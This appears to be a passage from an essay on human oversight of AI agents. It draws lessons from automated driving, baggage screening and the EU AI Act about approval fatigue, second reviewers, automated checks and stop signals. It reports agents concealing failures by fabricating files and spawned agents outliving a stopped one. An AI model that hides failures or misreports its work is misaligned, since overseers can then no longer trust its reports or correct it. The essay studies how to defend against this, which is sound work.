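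Hidden failures also make an agent seem more reliable than it is. Suppose 10 tasks in 100 contain a silent defect and the user catches 39 percent of those defects, the rate in the code-review experiment. The user sees about four failures and concludes that the agent is right 96 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent. A user who sensibly checks less when failures seem rare will then check too little.

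Unlike cars, agents also write accounts of their own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may therefore learn less than one who runs the code.

Nearly every driver could drive the car unaided, but a programmer may ask an agent for code in a language they barely know. Bainbridge's objection to having people check decisions they could not have made themselves is therefore stronger for agents than for cars. But it does not apply to every task, because someone who could not write a sorting program can still see whether a list is in order.

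The difficulty of catching rare failures, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect, is the finding most likely to carry over to AI agents because it also appears outside driving. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes it in baggage screening and in mammography, where only three to five in 1,000 screenings reveal a cancer.

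### Forty approvals in one night

Suppose an agent starts an eight-hour job on a company's billing software at 10 p.m. and makes 40 requests, one every 12 minutes. Thirty-four are to edit files or run tests, five are to contact outside services, and the last is to apply the changes to the live customer database.

| Arrangement | Overnight | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at every request | The agent stops at 10:12 p.m. | Answer a request every 12 minutes the next day |
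| Approve everything in advance | The agent finishes and changes the live database | Discover any damage in the morning |
| Let the agent edit a private copy, and hold the other six requests | The agent does whatever does not depend on those six | Decide the six in the morning |

Waiting is safe in the first arrangement, but it makes the agent almost useless at night, which gives the user a strong incentive to approve everything in advance. The third arrangement relies on the user being able to throw away a private copy. A user with half an hour in the morning can spend five minutes on each of the six requests, compared with 45 seconds on each of 40.

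A rule that the agent must always ask before accessing the live database works even if the agent detects no problem with its plan, whereas a takeover request depends on the car detecting a problem.

The third arrangement still has weaknesses. If the agent needs an outside service at 11 p.m., it may wait most of the night for an answer, so it should ask for foreseeable permissions before the user goes to bed. The database may also have changed by the time the user answers. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking authorisation when the agent acts, especially after a delay.

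More seriously, the 34 unreviewed actions may have left a silent defect in the code. Approving the last request puts the whole night's work into use, even though the request appears to concern only one command. The supervisor can read that command in five minutes, but reviewing the code would take far longer.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues take the pessimistic view that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's point about lost skills to people who hand work to an AI system. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users will then check the work even less carefully.

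The evidence for lost skills comes largely from people using AI to do a task. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence does not show that reviewing an agent's work makes people worse reviewers. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and do not measure it in a trained system.

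Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. However, participants in the code-review experiment caught more silent defects after they had seen their first results. Practice can evidently improve oversight, at least over a few hours, when people find out what they missed. It is much more doubtful that practice helps without that feedback.

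Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that an explanation helps only if the user pays attention to it, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Better tools also cannot stop an employer from demanding more approvals per hour.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. It is harder to dismiss the weaker objection that, as with cars, a more reliable agent could do less harm overall even if its overseer caught a smaller share of its failures.

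Researchers could test the central claim by planting errors in the same users' work for several months and comparing these users with others who regularly do the task by hand.

### Green's critique and Article 14

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021; not Marc Green, who analysed the Tempe crash) examined 41 policies from around the world, several years before AI agents were common. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

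Green's first criticism is that people cannot do what these policies require. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and their overrides tended to make decisions harsher and more racially unequal. But Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

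The second criticism is that a human overseer makes a bad system look acceptable and then takes the blame for it. After Detroit police arrested a man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible. The safety driver in Tempe was in a similar position.

The second criticism applies to agents more clearly than the first. A judge cannot check at the time whether a defendant will be arrested again, but an agent's user can often run the code and see what it does. In either case, an organisation can ask someone to respond to 40 approval prompts and later point out that a human approved the action.

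Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm. He leaves open how much oversight could improve with better design. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion has helped in some experiments.

The European Union's AI Act, which was only a proposal when Green wrote, relies partly on human overseers. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the provider must enable overseers, as appropriate, to:

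- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component. The date for stand-alone systems had been 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

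Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias may also help less than legislators hope. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with students who used a fallible automated aid in a flight simulation. Those whose training explained the bias followed an average of 2.6 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. They were no better at noticing events the aid had failed to report. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference to either kind of error.

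### Asking less often

Asking a reviewer for fewer approvals should leave more attention for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request and finds that referring more actions to that reviewer can make the system less safe. The study did not test people.

Filtering requests also has a cost, because the filter will let some dangerous actions through without asking. The share of dangerous actions that the person stops is the share that reaches them multiplied by the share they refuse. If they see everything and refuse 20 percent of the dangerous requests, they stop 20 percent. Suppose a filter passes on only 80 percent of the dangerous requests:

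0.8 × 50% = 40%, if the person now refuses half of them

0.8 × 20% = 16%, if the person is no more careful than before

The filter therefore helps only if people become more careful. The low-prevalence effect suggests they might, since dangerous requests would make up a larger share of what they see. But fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment.

### Planted failures

Airports insert fake images of weapons and other threats into baggage X-rays so that screeners see targets more often. Cymek describes this practice but does not measure its effect. The closest evidence from driving is the simulator study in which people stayed alert as long as the car occasionally missed a pedestrian. Any claim that planted failures would keep an agent's user alert over months still rests on analogy.

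They are already useful for measuring oversight, as in Anthropic's test. Reid and colleagues suggest also giving reviewers enough time to judge the same cases properly, then comparing their judgments with what they catch under a normal workload.

Measuring one reviewer's detection rate takes a while because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such data for surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

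### A second reviewer

If each of two reviewers catches 70 percent of errors and they work independently, together they should catch 91 percent, because both miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). In practice, each may try less hard because the other is there.

Skitka compared 48 individuals with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made about as many errors, even though both members were responsible for watching the instruments. The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result does not show how two undistracted people would have done. In a chemical-plant simulation cited by Cymek, two people working at the same time together checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person did alone.

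Working one after the other seems better. In one of Cymek's experiments, 57 people searched images resembling mammograms for a rare letter. The second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by a reliable first inspector, but the last quarter of the images lacked these marks.

| | One inspector | Two in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Time per image | 7.6 s | 16.0 s |
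| False alarms in the whole experiment | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, but the pairs still found nearly twice as many targets as people working alone. The pairs also took twice as long, so a single inspector with more time might have achieved some of the same gain.

An agent's code and logs remain available, so a second person can review them later without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. Two people in a car have to watch the road together, and the evidence for that arrangement is weaker. These experiments did not test whether a second person deters deliberate distraction, as Uber's second operator might have done.

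### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work, but they do not test any of these on people supervising agents. The evidence for these measures comes from the vigilance decrement and similar findings elsewhere, such as Cymek's experiment, in which people working alone spent less time on each image as the session went on.

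Breaks can restore only the attention that people had at the start, which was already poor among Anthropic's testers. Rotation also has a bigger drawback for agents than for cars, because a new reviewer has to learn what the agent was asked to do and what it has already changed, while a new driver can see the road at once. Time limits therefore make most sense for short, self-contained decisions.

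### Checks that do not need attention

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of automatic emergency braking is an automated check like Anthropic's, which stopped 89 percent of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6 percent. If the two failed independently, having the testers review the commands that passed the check would only reduce the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11 percent to 9.5 percent.

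Users and automated checks may well not fail independently. In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 students had to respond to 100 events. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to 89 events on average, compared with 84 for those without it. But when the aid failed to announce six events, the students using it missed an average of 2.4 of them, while those without it missed 0.2. The aid improved overall performance but made people worse at catching its failures. Users who know that an automated check is running on an AI agent may similarly stop looking for what the check misses.

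Reid and colleagues warn that an AI system that checks an agent may share the agent's blind spots. A fixed limit on an agent's access avoids this problem, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, whatever the agent, the checker or the user believes.

### When nobody answers

When a user doesn't answer a request for approval, an agent can treat the silence as a refusal and wait, much as a Level 3 car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre when the driver doesn't take over. This idea rests more on engineering logic than on experiments, and none of the studies of agent users measured how much harm it prevents. The case for it is still strong, because it does not require the person to notice anything.

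The agent has to be able to stop cleanly. If it pauses halfway through changing a billing database, billing may work for some customers' accounts and not for others. It may also have started other agents, which can keep running after the first one stops. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop signal on to all of them and giving each a time limit, so that any agent the signal does not reach eventually shuts down.
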